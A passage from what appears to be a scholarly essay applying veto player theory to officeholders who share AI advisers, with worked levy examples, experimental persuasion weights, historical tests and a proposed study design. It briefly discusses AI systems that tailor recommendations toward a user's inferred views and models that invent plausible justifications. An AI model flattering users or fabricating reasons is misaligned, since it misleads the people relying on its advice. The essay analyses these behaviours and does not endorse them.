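of the original distance. If w is 0.25 and half of the movement survives, the result is exactly 0.4. If 80 per cent survives, it is about 0.63, and if only 15 per cent survives, it is about 0.28. Regular advice could therefore take the House past the threshold even when no single conversation would. The formula assumes that the tenth conversation on a topic is as persuasive as the first, which seems generous, since the adviser will probably repeat its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real effects may depend on how often people talk to AI, but their participants had only one conversation on a proposal before the follow-up.

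### Whether the advice is one position

A high weight brings officeholders together only if they receive roughly the same recommendation. In the persuasion experiments, researchers could make an AI system argue for whichever side they chose, so recommendations can easily vary. Fisher and colleagues turned a single model into a liberal and a conservative one by adding a short instruction before each message. The neutral version refused to take a position on 76 per cent of the statements in a political questionnaire. Such an adviser has no position a on many issues, but it may still influence its users. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction.

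Conversations with the same model also differ. In the charity experiment, the chatbot said all 20 times it was asked that it would give the whole £97 to charity. But when it advised people in conversation, their donations did not rise. The paper concludes that a model's answers in isolation may not carry over to its advice, because the user also shapes the conversation.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tests this more directly. Participants discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it. The researchers compared each person's text with the chatbot's messages to that person, and with its messages to somebody else who had discussed the same dilemma with the same model. The texts were closer to the messages from the person's own conversation, so the chatbot influenced what people wrote. But people who had used the same company's chatbot did not write more similar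 advice as a group.

#### Similarity between models

The record of approvals and purchases shows that officeholders in different branches use different products, so agreement between models matters too. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked each model to write the most likely official justification. Another AI model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the justification that had accompanied the proposal.

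Two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic scored 4.63 or 4.64, and three models from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4.00. All six did best on proposals that followed a familiar pattern, such as those that put EU directives into Romanian law. They did worst on proposals with local political motives, such as funding for a particular religious institution, and made up plausible reasons for them.

The experiment suggests that choosing between leading companies makes little difference on routine bills, but the equal scores do not show that their models would give the same advice. Two answers can be equally close to an official text without resembling each other, and the models were guessing someone else's reasons, not recommending a policy. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and the leading models wrote more.

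There is better evidence that models share a general political direction. Lucau and Voicu cite a test of 24 models by David Rozado, in which most gave left-of-centre answers, and a study of 43 models in which 76 per cent preferred the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential race. A 2025 comparison of leading models put all of them left of centre, to different degrees. Another study found that ChatGPT's and Gemini's political leanings changed with the language of the question. These tests mostly used questionnaires written for people, and a model's preference for one party does not determine which levy it would recommend.

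Models that lean the same way could act as a loosely shared adviser, but even small differences in their recommendations would change the threshold. If the House's system recommends 8 per cent instead of 7, the House has to move only a third of the way towards that figure before it accepts a rise. If it recommends 6, the House has to move half the way. The recommendations of the Senate's and the President's systems hardly matter as long as both players still want a rise.

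#### Answers that follow the user

Sycophancy would reduce how far advice moves users towards one position, but the weight of advice does not measure this reduction. Suppose a system that would otherwise recommend a moves its recommendation a share s of the way towards the user's own position. A user who gives this recommendation a weight of w then moves only w(1 − s) of the way to a.

In the levy example, let s be 0.4. The system recommends 5 per cent to the House, which wants 2, and 7.4 to the President, who wants 8. If both give the advice a weight of 0.5, the House moves to 3.5 and the President to 7.7. An experimenter comparing the House's move with the advice it received would record a weight of 0.5, but the House has moved only 0.3 of the way to 7 and would still veto any rise. At that weight, the House reaches the threshold of 0.4 only if s is 0.2 or less.

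A system could tailor its answers to a user who hasn't stated a political view by inferring one from the wording of a question, earlier conversations or files it can search. Because only the House's version of Copilot can search a user's files, the two chambers could receive differently tailored answers from the same product. If a system tailored its answers completely, so that s was 1, no officeholder would move, however much they trusted it.

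### Changed beliefs and changed goals

Advice can change the policy someone supports without changing their goals. The House may want a levy of 2 per cent because it cares about jobs and believes a higher levy would destroy many of them. If an AI system convinces it that few jobs would be lost, the House might support 4.5 per cent while caring about jobs as much as before.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Participants who wanted to make money had no reason to choose the worse fund, so the chatbot had presumably changed what they believed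 about the funds. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as the bank's own chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

AI advice can also change people's goals. In the dilemma experiment, people's value priorities shifted towards personal concerns after they talked to a chatbot, but only temporarily. The winset depends only on which policies the veto players support, so it is the same whether a given change in support comes from their beliefs or their goals. The difference may matter later, because new evidence about jobs could reverse a change in the House's beliefs but not a change in its goals.

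### Comparing the measured weights with the threshold

The next table applies the measured weights to the levy example. The levy is at 4 per cent, the recommendation is 7 per cent, and all three players have the same weight. The two political rows use the calculation for a person who starts at 50 on the 100-point scale.

| Source of the weight | w | House's ideal rate | Winset |
|---|---|---|---|
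| Adviser described as low quality (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.32 | 3.6 | empty |
| Adviser described as high quality (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.48 | 4.4 | 4 to 4.8 |
| Personal AI, average of participants (Liu and Sinchaisri) | 0.41 | 4.05 | 4 to 4.1 |
| Personal AI, fitted to all forecasts (Liu and Sinchaisri) | 0.55 | 4.75 | 4 to 5.5 |
| City's AI system, fitted to all forecasts (Liu and Sinchaisri) | 0.65 | 5.25 | 4 to 6.5 |
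| Political conversation with AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 0.28 | 3.4 | empty |
| The same, five to ten months later | 0.04 | 2.2 | empty |

The measured weights for forecasts are mostly close to the threshold of 0.4 or above it, while those for political opinions are below it. The fitted weight for the personal assistant could be on either side, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70. The threshold varies with the levy in force, so weights in this range would make some policies easier to change but not others.

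The participants in these experiments were students, online survey workers and other members of the public. Some played officials, such as the mayors and city managers, but they had no voters, party leaders or public record to consider. A real House leader who has campaigned for a low levy would find it politically damaging to support a higher one, even if a chatbot's arguments seemed convincing.

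Officeholders also tend to know more about their subjects than survey participants do, and confident people discount advice more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Staff, lobbyists and colleagues also compete for officeholders' attention. When Liu and Sinchaisri's participants saw a competing recommendation, the weight they gave their personal assistant's advice was well below the threshold. These differences suggest that officeholders would move less than the people in the experiments.

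Other differences point the opposite way. Officeholders choose their own chatbot, so they probably trust it more than a stranger's advice, and they can return to it whenever they like. They must also vote on many subjects on which they have no settled view. Fisher and colleagues found the same effects among participants who had known nothing about the topic, and a legislator voting on an obscure amendment may be in much the same situation. Shared advice is therefore more likely to bring veto players together on minor technical bills than on a payroll levy that their parties have fought over for years. Lucau and Voicu's results suggest that the advice will also be least reliable on minor bills with an unusual local purpose.

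## Does policy change more when veto players are close together?

Shared advice might bring officeholders closer together, but that would make policy easier to change only if Tsebelis is right that distance between veto players limits change. Political scientists have tested this claim since the late 1990s, mostly on coalition governments in Western Europe. Many found that governments of like-minded parties change policy more, but the effect is often small and seems to depend on the type of government.

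### Labour laws in Western Europe

Tsebelis ran the best-known test in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He counted significant laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991, using an International Labour Organization (ILO) database and an encyclopaedia of labour law. For each government, he used expert placements of parties on a left-right scale to measure the distance between the two most extreme veto players. The veto players were usually coalition partners, but he also included a president or an upper house with a veto and a different political majority. Parties in between did not affect the measure, as the absorption rule requires.

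*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) puts the total at 75 laws, or about one every two years in each country. Tsebelis found that governments with more distant veto players passed fewer, even after he allowed for how long each government lasted and how far it differed from the one before. The gap is substantial for such rare laws, since according to Ganghof the government with the widest range of parties passed about one fewer, on average, than a single-party government.

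Ganghof also points out that the relationship is no longer statistically significant when four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, are excluded. Three of them were in office for an unusually long time and so had longer to pass laws.

Close veto players can change policy but do not have to, so the theory predicts the spread of results as well as the average. Governments whose parties are far apart should nearly all pass few laws, while governments of like-minded parties should differ widely, because some will want change and others will be content with the laws they inherit. Tsebelis also found that the number of laws varied more among governments with closer veto players. For example, three governments with distant partners might pass 0, 0 and 1 laws, while three with close partners pass 0, 1 and 5. The close government that passed nothing fits the theory, but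 a distant government that passed 5 would be evidence against it.

The spread of outcomes also matters in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), where Tsebelis built an index of how hard it is to amend the constitutions of 94 democracies. He argues that significant amendments can happen only if a constitution is fairly easy to amend, but that an easy procedure does not bring them about. The data fit this argument when he used a statistical model that lets the spread vary with rigidity.

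Likewise, if officeholders who share an AI adviser converged in their positions and no new laws followed, that would not refute the theory. A few years of legislative records from one country could therefore hardly settle whether shared advice matters.

### Budgets, taxes and reforms

Later researchers looked at other policies and more countries. The table gives the results of five tests, by Tsebelis and Chang; Bräuninger; Becher; Conley and Bekafigo; and Boockmann, as Angelova and colleagues summarise them.

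| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tsebelis and Chang | Budgets of 19 OECD countries, 1973–1990 | Budgets changed less when veto players were further apart |
| Bräuninger | Government spending in 19 OECD countries over about 30 years | Veto players had a substantial effect on changes in spending |
| Becher | Labour market reforms in 20 democracies, 1973–2000 | Veto players limited ministers' power to set the agenda |
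| Conley and Bekafigo | Significant bills in Ireland, 1949–2000 | Distance had only a marginal negative effect |
| Boockmann | Ratification of 52 ILO conventions in 17 democracies | No support for the theory |

Budgets have an advantage over laws as evidence because researchers do not have to decide which changes are significant and can locate the status quo more easily. In a study of German spending that Tsebelis describes, Kathleen Bawn used the previous year's allocation as the status quo. She separated the items that the Social Democrats favoured from those that the Christian Democrats favoured. Spending on the Social Democrats' items rose when they joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats in 1966. It stayed the same when they became the senior party in a new coalition with the Free Democrats in 1969. Bawn's explanation is that the Free Democrats, who could refuse an increase,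 wanted to hold spending down.

Tsebelis expects many veto players to preserve whatever pattern already exists. Some economists argued instead that many veto players lead to high deficits, because each protects its own spending and nobody will accept the cuts. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players kept their old habits. Italy had high debts and went on running high deficits, while Switzerland had low debts and low deficits. The economists' theory cannot explain Switzerland's low deficits. Single-party governments could break with the past in either direction. Daniel Treisman found similar persistence in inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Federal states, which have more veto players, tended to keep inflation low if they were rich and high if they were developing.

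Angelova and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, and over 200 from the OECD, and recorded about 5,600 reform measures on welfare, labour, taxes and the economy in 13 West European countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. They counted each measure in a package separately, so one 2002 German law counted once for new job subsidies for older unemployed people and again for weaker employment protection. The data include roughly 20 measures per country per year, compared with half a law in Tsebelis's study.

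Governments introduced more reforms during economic crises and when they differed more from the governments before them. Across all governments, distance between the parties had no detectable effect. But in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their parliamentary majority if any party left, greater distance between the most extreme parties significantly reduced the number of reforms. In his labour law data, Tsebelis had also found a significant effect only for minimal winning cabinets.

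This is expected if the power to veto matters, not just the number of parties. A coalition with a party to spare can outvote that party, and a minority government needs votes from outside, so in both cases the governing parties are not the same as the actors whose consent is required. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the President must normally all consent, and their consent is enough. American lawmaking therefore resembles the minimal winning case, where the theory did best, more than the other two cases. A separate study of 16 Western OECD countries by Leibrecht and Scharler also found that a structural fiscal change was less likely when veto players had differing political preferences.

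### Removing vetoes in Europe

In the European Union, the number of vetoes changed while the member states stayed much the same. The treaties had long allowed the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote on laws, to decide some matters by qualified majority. But an agreement called the Luxembourg compromise had made unanimity the norm, so every government held a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, brought qualified majority voting into use. Tsebelis counts this as a change from many veto players to one collective veto player. The Union then adopted hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years.

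The courts' role also changed in the direction Tsebelis expects. While the Council needed unanimity, the European Court of Justice took many of the decisions that pushed integration forward, since governments could rarely agree to overrule it. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the court became less active once majority voting began.

The example is hard to interpret because every government had to approve the Act itself. They may have done so because they already agreed on the single market, in which case some of the laws could have passed under unanimity. The voting rule and the governments' positions probably both changed, and the number of new laws alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. The same problem would arise if American officeholders began to agree more in the same years that they began to use AI.

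### Results that go the other way

The main unfavourable result comes from the United States. James Sundquist and Morris Fiorina argued that divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers, produces fewer significant laws. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted 267 important laws passed between the late 1940s and 1990. Each Congress passed an average of 12.8 under unified government and 11.7 under divided government, a difference too small to support the argument.

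Tsebelis replies that the filibuster forces the majority to seek votes from the other party even when it controls both chambers and the presidency. That is plausible, but if every significant bill needs support from both parties, party control barely changes who has to agree, so comparing unified with divided government can't support the theory either. Sarah Binder's 1999 study of gridlock from 1947 to 1996 is more useful because she compared the laws passed with the issues on the political agenda and considered the distance between the two chambers. She found more deadlock when they were further apart.

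Evidence from outside Western Europe raises a different problem. Ganghof notes that Joel Hellman found more substantial reform under governments with more parties in countries moving from communism to a market economy. In *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky (2010) argue that this happens because some industries profit from a half-finished reform, for example by buying at controlled prices and selling at market prices, and lobby to keep it that way. Each extra veto player is another actor they must win over, which weakens their influence. Gehlbach and Malesky found that more veto players were associated with more reform in the post-communist countries.

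Tsebelis's geometry rules out this pattern only if the players' positions are fixed, and a lobby can change what the players want. If veto players do hinder lobbies, then absorbing some veto players through shared advice could slow reform in areas where a lobby prefers to leave the reform half-finished.

Much of this work barely covers presidents. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga point out that early studies of vetoes in presidential systems did not always use the same assumptions, or even the same vocabulary, as research on parliaments, and that attempts to connect the two came late.

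### The American count after 1992

Tsebelis's treatment of the United States shows how much can depend on whether close players count as one. In the 1992 election, Bill Clinton won the presidency and the Democrats kept both chambers of Congress. In 1995, Tsebelis applied his original absorption rule and counted the House, the Senate and the President as a single veto player. A single veto player can replace any policy except its own favourite, so the count implied that the Democrats could change almost any law they wanted to.

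Clinton's main project, health insurance reform, failed in 1994. By 2000, Tsebelis described the three veto players of 1993 and 1994 as close together but "not identical". His explanation of the failure depends on the gaps between them, because a single veto player who wanted the plan could have passed it.

The levy scale shows how far the two counts can differ. Suppose the House wants 5 per cent, the Senate 5.5 and the President 6. Someone who counts them as one player would place that player at 5.5. The table compares the rates this one player would accept with those all three would accept.

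| Levy in force | One player at 5.5 | Players at 5, 5.5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 2 to 8 |
| 4.8 | 4.8 to 6.2 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| 5.3 | 5.3 to 5.7 | none |

Treating neighbouring veto players as one causes little error when the levy is far from what everyone wants, since the estimated winset is only a sixth too long. When the levy is 4.8 per cent, the estimate is more than three times too long, and at 5.3 per cent it includes a change that the real players would block. Treating them as one is therefore safe only when the gaps between them are small compared with their distance from the status quo. The same holds for officeholders whose positions have moved close together, but not become identical, because of shared advice.

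There is also a simpler account of the health plan's failure. Tsebelis reports that when the draft prepared under Hillary Clinton reached Congress, several committees proposed so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed. He argues that in a presidential system, Congress writes the bill and the president can only accept or reject it. After two years of preparation, the White House had a plan, but Congress had no agreed bill to vote on. Even when veto players hold close positions, nobody may produce a proposal inside the winset.

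The case also illustrates a warning in Ganghof's review that an analyst who is flexible enough about what the players want, and about which groups count as players, can nearly always find a veto player explanation. His example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform. The British government, usually a textbook case of a single veto player, made concessions on its plan, and Bonoli explained them by splitting the executive into separate players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may instead have formed a better idea of the plan's costs. Tsebelis's change to the American count is reasonable, but a count that analysts settle after seeing the outcome is weak evidence for the theory.

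### Henisz's index

Witold Henisz, a management scholar, built an index of political constraints that adjusts the count of veto points for party alignment. He wanted to measure how credible a government's promises to investors are, and he used the index to study investment and economic growth. A version of the calculation for the president and Congress can be done by hand.

Suppose policy runs along a line from 0 to 1, and each actor's ideal point is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. If there are k actors, their ideal points divide the line, on average, into k + 1 equal parts. The two outermost actors have k − 1 of these parts between them, so the expected distance between them is

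(k − 1) / (k + 1).

Henisz uses the expected length of the unanimity core as the level of constraint. A president who rules alone scores 0. Adding one independent chamber raises the score to 1/3, a second raises it to 1/2, and a third independent veto point would raise it to 3/5. Each extra veto adds less than the one before, because a new actor is more likely to fall between the others as their number grows.

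Henisz then stops counting actors from the president's party. If the president's party controls the House but not the Senate, k falls from three to two and the score from 1/2 to 1/3. If it controls both chambers, the score is 0. Finally, he adjusts for how divided each chamber is. Divisions raise the score when the chamber is on the president's side, because the president's allies are less reliable, and lower it when the chamber is hostile, because the president can look for votes among its factions.

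Without that last adjustment, the index would repeat the mistake of the 1995 count and show Clinton facing no constraints. Even with it, the index depends on parties and seats, so it would miss any convergence caused by advice. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President are independent and all give the same recommendation a weight of one-third. Every distance between them shrinks by a third, and the expected core falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The index would remain at 1/2, even though the core had shrunk as much as it would if the president's party had won the House.

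### Ganghof's criticisms

Ganghof sorts the problems of veto player research into three groups: measuring what the players want, identifying who they are, and showing that they are alike in the ways the theory assumes.

#### Measuring preferences

Surveys that place parties on a left-right scale mostly capture the outcomes that parties want, such as growth or equality. Tsebelis's theory is about the policies that parties support, which also depend on their beliefs about what works.

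Ganghof's main example is the wave of tax cuts that followed the American tax reform of 1986. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player cut their top rates on companies and individuals by less. But the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain did. Tsebelis remarked that partisanship was "immaterial" once these governments had decided on cuts. Ganghof argues that left-wing parties decided on them because finance ministers everywhere had come to believe that high rates were too costly.

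If beliefs converged between countries, they probably also converged between the veto players within each country, and the number of veto players would then matter little. Ganghof presents evidence for this elsewhere, and he points out that Tsebelis and Jeannette Money were wrong not to count Australia's Senate as a second veto player on money bills. This episode is the closest historical parallel to officeholders who share an adviser. New information moved parties with different goals towards the same policy, and large changes passed in systems with several veto players. Measuring only the parties' general ideology would have missed this convergence.

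The same gap affects Tsebelis's labour law study. Ganghof argues that if the results had not supported the theory, most people would have blamed the crude measure of party positions rather than the theory. Because the test could not have refuted the theory, it does little to confirm it. He therefore prefers to call veto player theory a coherent framework that yields testable claims only when researchers add assumptions about what the players want.

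Tsebelis accepts that nobody can usually locate the status quo in advance, since a new labour law may touch pay, safety and sick leave at once. His partial reply is that veto players who span the political spectrum can agree on very little wherever the status quo is, so the theory still makes a prediction about the average over many laws. Angelova and colleagues try to locate the status quo by averaging the positions of the governments in office over the previous four years, weighting each party by its seats. This is crude, but it at least reflects that present law is mostly the work of earlier governments.

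#### Identifying veto players

Tsebelis treats every party in a coalition as a veto player, including those whose votes the government does not need, because ignoring a partner has political costs. He leaves out opposition parties that support a minority government, arguing that such governments are usually in the centre and have enough control of the agenda to get their way. Critics doubt both decisions. When Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini counted these supporting parties as veto players, their model fitted the data considerably better.

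Ganghof traces the dispute to the assumption that an actor accepts any gain, however small. An opposition party may lose votes by helping the government succeed, so it may refuse a small gain. He therefore proposes a sacrifice ratio, which is the largest distance from its ideal point at which an actor will accept a new policy, divided by the distance from its ideal point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1. In the levy example, the levy stands at 4 per cent and the House, having followed the advice halfway, wants 4.5. With a ratio of 1, it accepts any rate from 4 to 5. With a ratio of 0.6, it accepts only rates from 4.2 to 4.8. An AI adviser may change what the House thinks is good policy without changing this ratio, which depends on elections.

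Even a chamber with a formal veto may count as a veto player only some of the time. Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and Reform Policy*, examined the German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998. The upper house, the Bundesrat, counted as a third veto player only when the opposition controlled it. The coalition began with 35 of the 69 votes, a bare majority. By late 1999 it had 23 and the opposition 28. The other 18 belonged to states governed by mixed coalitions, which abstained when their coalition partners disagreed. An abstention had the same effect as a vote against, so the government needed 12 of the 18 and could not know in advance whether it would get them.

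The Bundesrat can veto only laws that require its consent, which are a little over half of German laws. Governments have learned to split a bill so that the part they care about does not need that consent. Merkel concludes that just counting veto players can give arbitrary results, and that analysts must identify them separately for each policy and period.

#### Establishing equivalence

Two institutions with the same formal veto may restrain a government to different degrees. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) argue this in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, drawing on 21 advanced democracies between 1955 and 2015, and propose an index of how much each institution restricts lawmaking and the formation of governments.

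Tsebelis expects courts to be mostly absorbed, because parties appoint judges whose positions they know. Ganghof replies that parties may know only what outcomes a judge favours. In Germany, parties and judges all accepted the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally, but parties kept supporting unequal taxes because they also had to consider budgets, efficiency and voters. The Constitutional Court had to consider what was legally defensible, and became a crucial veto player on tax. Judges and legislators who consulted the same AI system could diverge for the same reason, since they would ask it different questions and use the answers differently.

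### How to test for an effect of shared advice

Ganghof's objections are a reason to measure positions directly instead of inferring them from party membership or from the laws that pass. Researchers could do this when one branch changes its AI supplier, because the change affects the advice that branch receives but not the advice the others receive.

Suppose the House and the Senate both use a system that recommends a levy of 7 per cent, and both give the advice a weight of 0.2. Without the advice, the House would want 2 per cent and the Senate 5. With it, they want 3 and 5.4. The Senate then switches to a system that recommends 4 per cent, and its ideal rate falls to 4.8. The gap between the chambers narrows from 2.4 points to 1.8, although they no longer share an adviser. Researchers who checked only whether the chambers drifted apart after the switch would wrongly conclude that sharing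 an adviser had not brought them closer.

What they should look for is movement towards the new recommendation. If the advice weight stays the same, then

change in position = w × (new recommendation − old recommendation).

Here the Senate moved by −0.6 and the recommendation by −3, which gives back the weight of 0.2. If a recession had meanwhile lowered everyone's preferred levy by 0.5, the Senate would have moved by −1.1 and the House by −0.5. Subtracting the House's movement from the Senate's again leaves −0.6. A study could proceed as follows:

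1. Before the switch, put the same policy questions to the old and new systems many times, in the kind of wording that staff use, and record the recommendations.
2. Separate the issues on which the systems disagree from those on which they agree.
3. Ask members or senior staff in both chambers for their positions on all these issues, before the switch and some months after it.
4. Compare how far the two chambers moved.

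If the advice matters, the chamber that switched systems should move towards the new system's recommendations where the old and new systems disagree, and should move no differently from the other chamber where the two systems agree.

Recorded votes are the obvious alternative to asking members for their positions. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, tested models of the veto on bargaining between presidents and Congress from 1961 to 1986. The data supported the basic idea that control of the agenda matters, but not several of the detailed predictions. Political scientists also routinely place presidents and legislators on one scale, using legislators' votes and the positions that presidents announce on the same bills. But such scales mostly show who stands to the left or right of whom. If every member moved two points in the same direction, and the bills moved too,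 the scores might not change. Votes also reflect party pressure as well as members' own views, and using votes to measure the positions that are supposed to explain votes is circular. Asking members identical questions before and after the switch avoids these problems, though they might refuse to answer or say what their party wants to hear.

Which switch researchers study also matters. The president's February 2026 order that agencies stop using Claude would make a poor test, because agencies are not veto players and the political dispute behind the order could have changed officials' views by itself. The Senate would make a better one, since each employee may choose a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. Comparing offices would give researchers up to 100 cases instead of one chamber. Offices that choose different products may differ in other ways, so the cleanest design would randomly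 assign the products to offices that agreed to take part.

Such a trial could detect a large effect but might miss a small one. Suppose the two systems' recommendations are 30 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100, and 50 offices use each system. The weight of 0.28 from Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments would separate the groups by 8.4 points, and the weight of 0.04 that remained months later would separate them by 1.2. If the offices' answers typically changed by about 15 points for unrelated reasons, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 3 points, small enough to detect the larger effect but not the smaller one. Asking each office about 25 issues would reduce the standard error to 0.6 if its answers varied independently, which is just small enough to detect the smaller effect.

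## Would shared advice bring rapid, coordinated change?

Even if shared advice brought the veto players close enough to agree on a new law, the old one might stay in force. A larger winset contains more policies that could pass, but somebody still has to draft one and want it enough to spend time on it. The studies of coalition governments are consistent with this, since some like-minded governments changed very little.

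### Who makes the proposal

Tsebelis holds that Congress usually sets the agenda in a presidential system, as it did with Clinton's health plan, and that the government sets it in a parliamentary one. When two chambers both have a veto, a conference committee with members from each often writes the final text, so its membership and voting rule affect the result. An American conference committee needs a majority of each chamber's delegation, while a German one decides by simple majority.

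A committee that votes may have no single favourite policy. To handle this, Tsebelis relies on his work with Jeannette Money, which found that if members can make binding agreements, their proposal will be close to the one a single actor at the committee's centre would make. The levy examples can therefore keep treating the proposer as one actor.

In his 2002 book, Tsebelis holds that the agenda setter matters less as policy stability rises. If nothing can pass, it makes no difference who proposes. In the levy example, the proposer also hardly matters when the advice weight w is close to 1. The levy stands at 4 per cent, the House wants 2, the Senate 5 and the President 8, and the AI system recommends 7. Once w passes 0.4, if the House proposes, it gets its ideal rate, 2 + 5w. If the President proposes, the result is the highest rate the House will accept, 10w, or the President's own ideal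 rate, 8 − w, whichever is lower. The gap between the two results grows from 0.5 points at w = 0.5 to 1.6 points at about w = 0.73, then shrinks to 0.6 points at w = 0.9 and to zero at w = 1.

When positions nearly coincide, the proposer can choose from a wide range of policies but has little reason to choose differently from what the others would. The proposer still decides whether and when to introduce a bill. At intermediate weights, the choice of proposer still affects the levy, even if the others absorb the proposer's veto, as they do the Senate's. At w = 0.75, the levy is 6.5 per cent if the Senate writes the bill and 7.25 per cent if the President does.

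Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, show that an extra veto player can increase change if it also gains the right to propose. Suppose the levy is 2 per cent and the House, deciding alone, would raise it to its ideal rate of 4. Now add a President who wants 7, holds a veto and makes the offer. The House prefers any levy between 2 and 6 to the old one, so the President can get it raised to just under 6. This works only when all the veto players want to move policy in the same direction. If the levy started at 5, the House alone would cut it to 4, but the President would block the cut.

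Their data on 24 post-communist countries fit this account. Countries with more veto players reformed more while the old socialist system was largely intact and most politicians wanted to leave it. After the first reforms, when politicians disagreed about what to do next, countries with more veto players reformed less. Counting the vetoes that shared advice absorbs is therefore not enough to predict how far policy will move.

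Absorption does not make a chamber act quickly either. Tsebelis and Money found that a second chamber affects legislation even when both chambers have the same party composition, because it can delay bills. The British House of Lords has killed bills by delaying them until an election. Two chambers that agreed completely about the levy would still have to schedule two debates and two votes, and a chamber in a hurry might make concessions to the other to save time.

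### When the recommendation changes

So far the AI system has recommended one rate, but companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may give different advice. Suppose, for illustration, that an update after the first round of legislation changes the recommended levy from 7 to 3 per cent.

If each player's position is always a mixture of its original view and the current recommendation, then after the update the House wants 2 + w, the Senate 5 − 2w and the President 8 − 5w. The new status quo is the levy the players adopted in the first round. The table gives the levy after the first recommendation and after the update, for each possible proposer. Where another player's limit binds, the actual levy stops just short of the figure shown.

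| Advice weight w | House proposes | Senate proposes | President proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5, then 4.5 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| 0.6 | 5, then 5 | 6, then 4 | 6, then 5 |
| 0.75 | 5.75, then 2.75 | 6.5, then 3.5 | 7.25, then 4.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.5, then 2.9 | 6.8, then 3.2 | 7.1, then 3.5 |
| 1 | 7, then 3 | 7, then 3 | 7, then 3 |

If the officeholders defer completely to the adviser, the levy goes from 4 to 7 and then to 3. At w = 0.5 it reaches at most 5 and stays there, because the President now wants 5.5 and vetoes any cut.

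The President, who blocked nothing in the first round, is the obstacle in the second. A cut can pass only if the President's ideal rate, 8 − 5w, is below the levy in force. If the Senate or the President proposed the first rise, the levy near the threshold is 10w, so w must exceed 8/15, or about 0.53. If the House proposed it, the levy is 2 + 5w, and w must exceed 0.6. A smaller first step is harder to reverse. (If the players instead started from where the first round of advice had left them, the thresholds would be slightly lower, at about 0.52 and 0.58.)

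In every row, the first round leaves the levy inside the new unanimity core, where no further proposal can pass. Policy under strong shared advice is therefore stable between updates but can jump at each one. The stronger the advice, the smaller the update needed to change the levy. If the Senate proposes, the levy can be cut at w = 0.5 only if the recommendation falls from 7 to below 2. The recommendation has to fall below 6 at w = 0.75, and only below about 6.7 at w = 0.9.

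Veto players with separate sources of advice rarely change their minds together. Suppose each of the three has a one in ten chance of turning against the levy in a given year. If their views are independent, the chance that all three turn against it in the same year is one in 1,000. If all three adopt one system's recommendations, the chance is one in ten. An update to that system could also change its recommendations on many subjects at once, so several laws might become open to change in the same month.

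This weakens a reassuring point in Gehlbach and Malesky's paper. They argue that the institutions that help a reform pass may also protect it afterwards, because several players would have to turn against it to undo it. That protection fails if they all turn against it at once.

### Officeholders who expect an update

In the table, everyone votes for whichever option they prefer today, but officeholders who know that the advice will change may plan for it. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) model a proposer and a veto player who set a policy twice, with a possible change of officeholders in between. The first policy becomes the status quo for the second decision. A proposer who expects a friendlier veto player later may hold back now, because a partial reform would make that player happier with the status quo and so less willing to accept a large change.

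An expected update to the AI system could delay a bill, as an expected election could. Suppose the levy is 4 per cent. The President does not use the system and wants 8, while the House follows the system's advice and wants 4.5. Everyone expects the next version to move the House to 6. If the President takes a levy of 5 now, the House will later accept at most 7, but if the President waits, the House will accept 8. Waiting makes the levy one point lower this year and one point higher in every later year, so a patient President sends no bill, even though the winset is not empty.

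Politicians sometimes reason like this. In 1969, left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat their own government's plan to reform it, because they feared a reformed chamber would last longer. The same model can also predict faster change. A proposer who expects deadlock later has reason to act at once, so a President who feared that the update would turn the House against the levy would push a rise through before the update.

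Officeholders who anticipate later disagreements may even block changes that they all currently favour. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that negotiations between players with almost the same preferences can reach complete gridlock if the players are patient enough. Suppose the levy is 4, the House wants 4.6 and the President wants 5. Both prefer 5 to 4. But the House expects to want 3 next year, while the President will still want 5 and will veto any cut. If the House accepts 5, it will be 0.4 points from its ideal rate this year and 2 points next year, a total of 2.4. If it keeps the levy at 4, the distances are 0.6 and 1, a total of 1.6, so a House that gives both years equal weight will refuse the increase.

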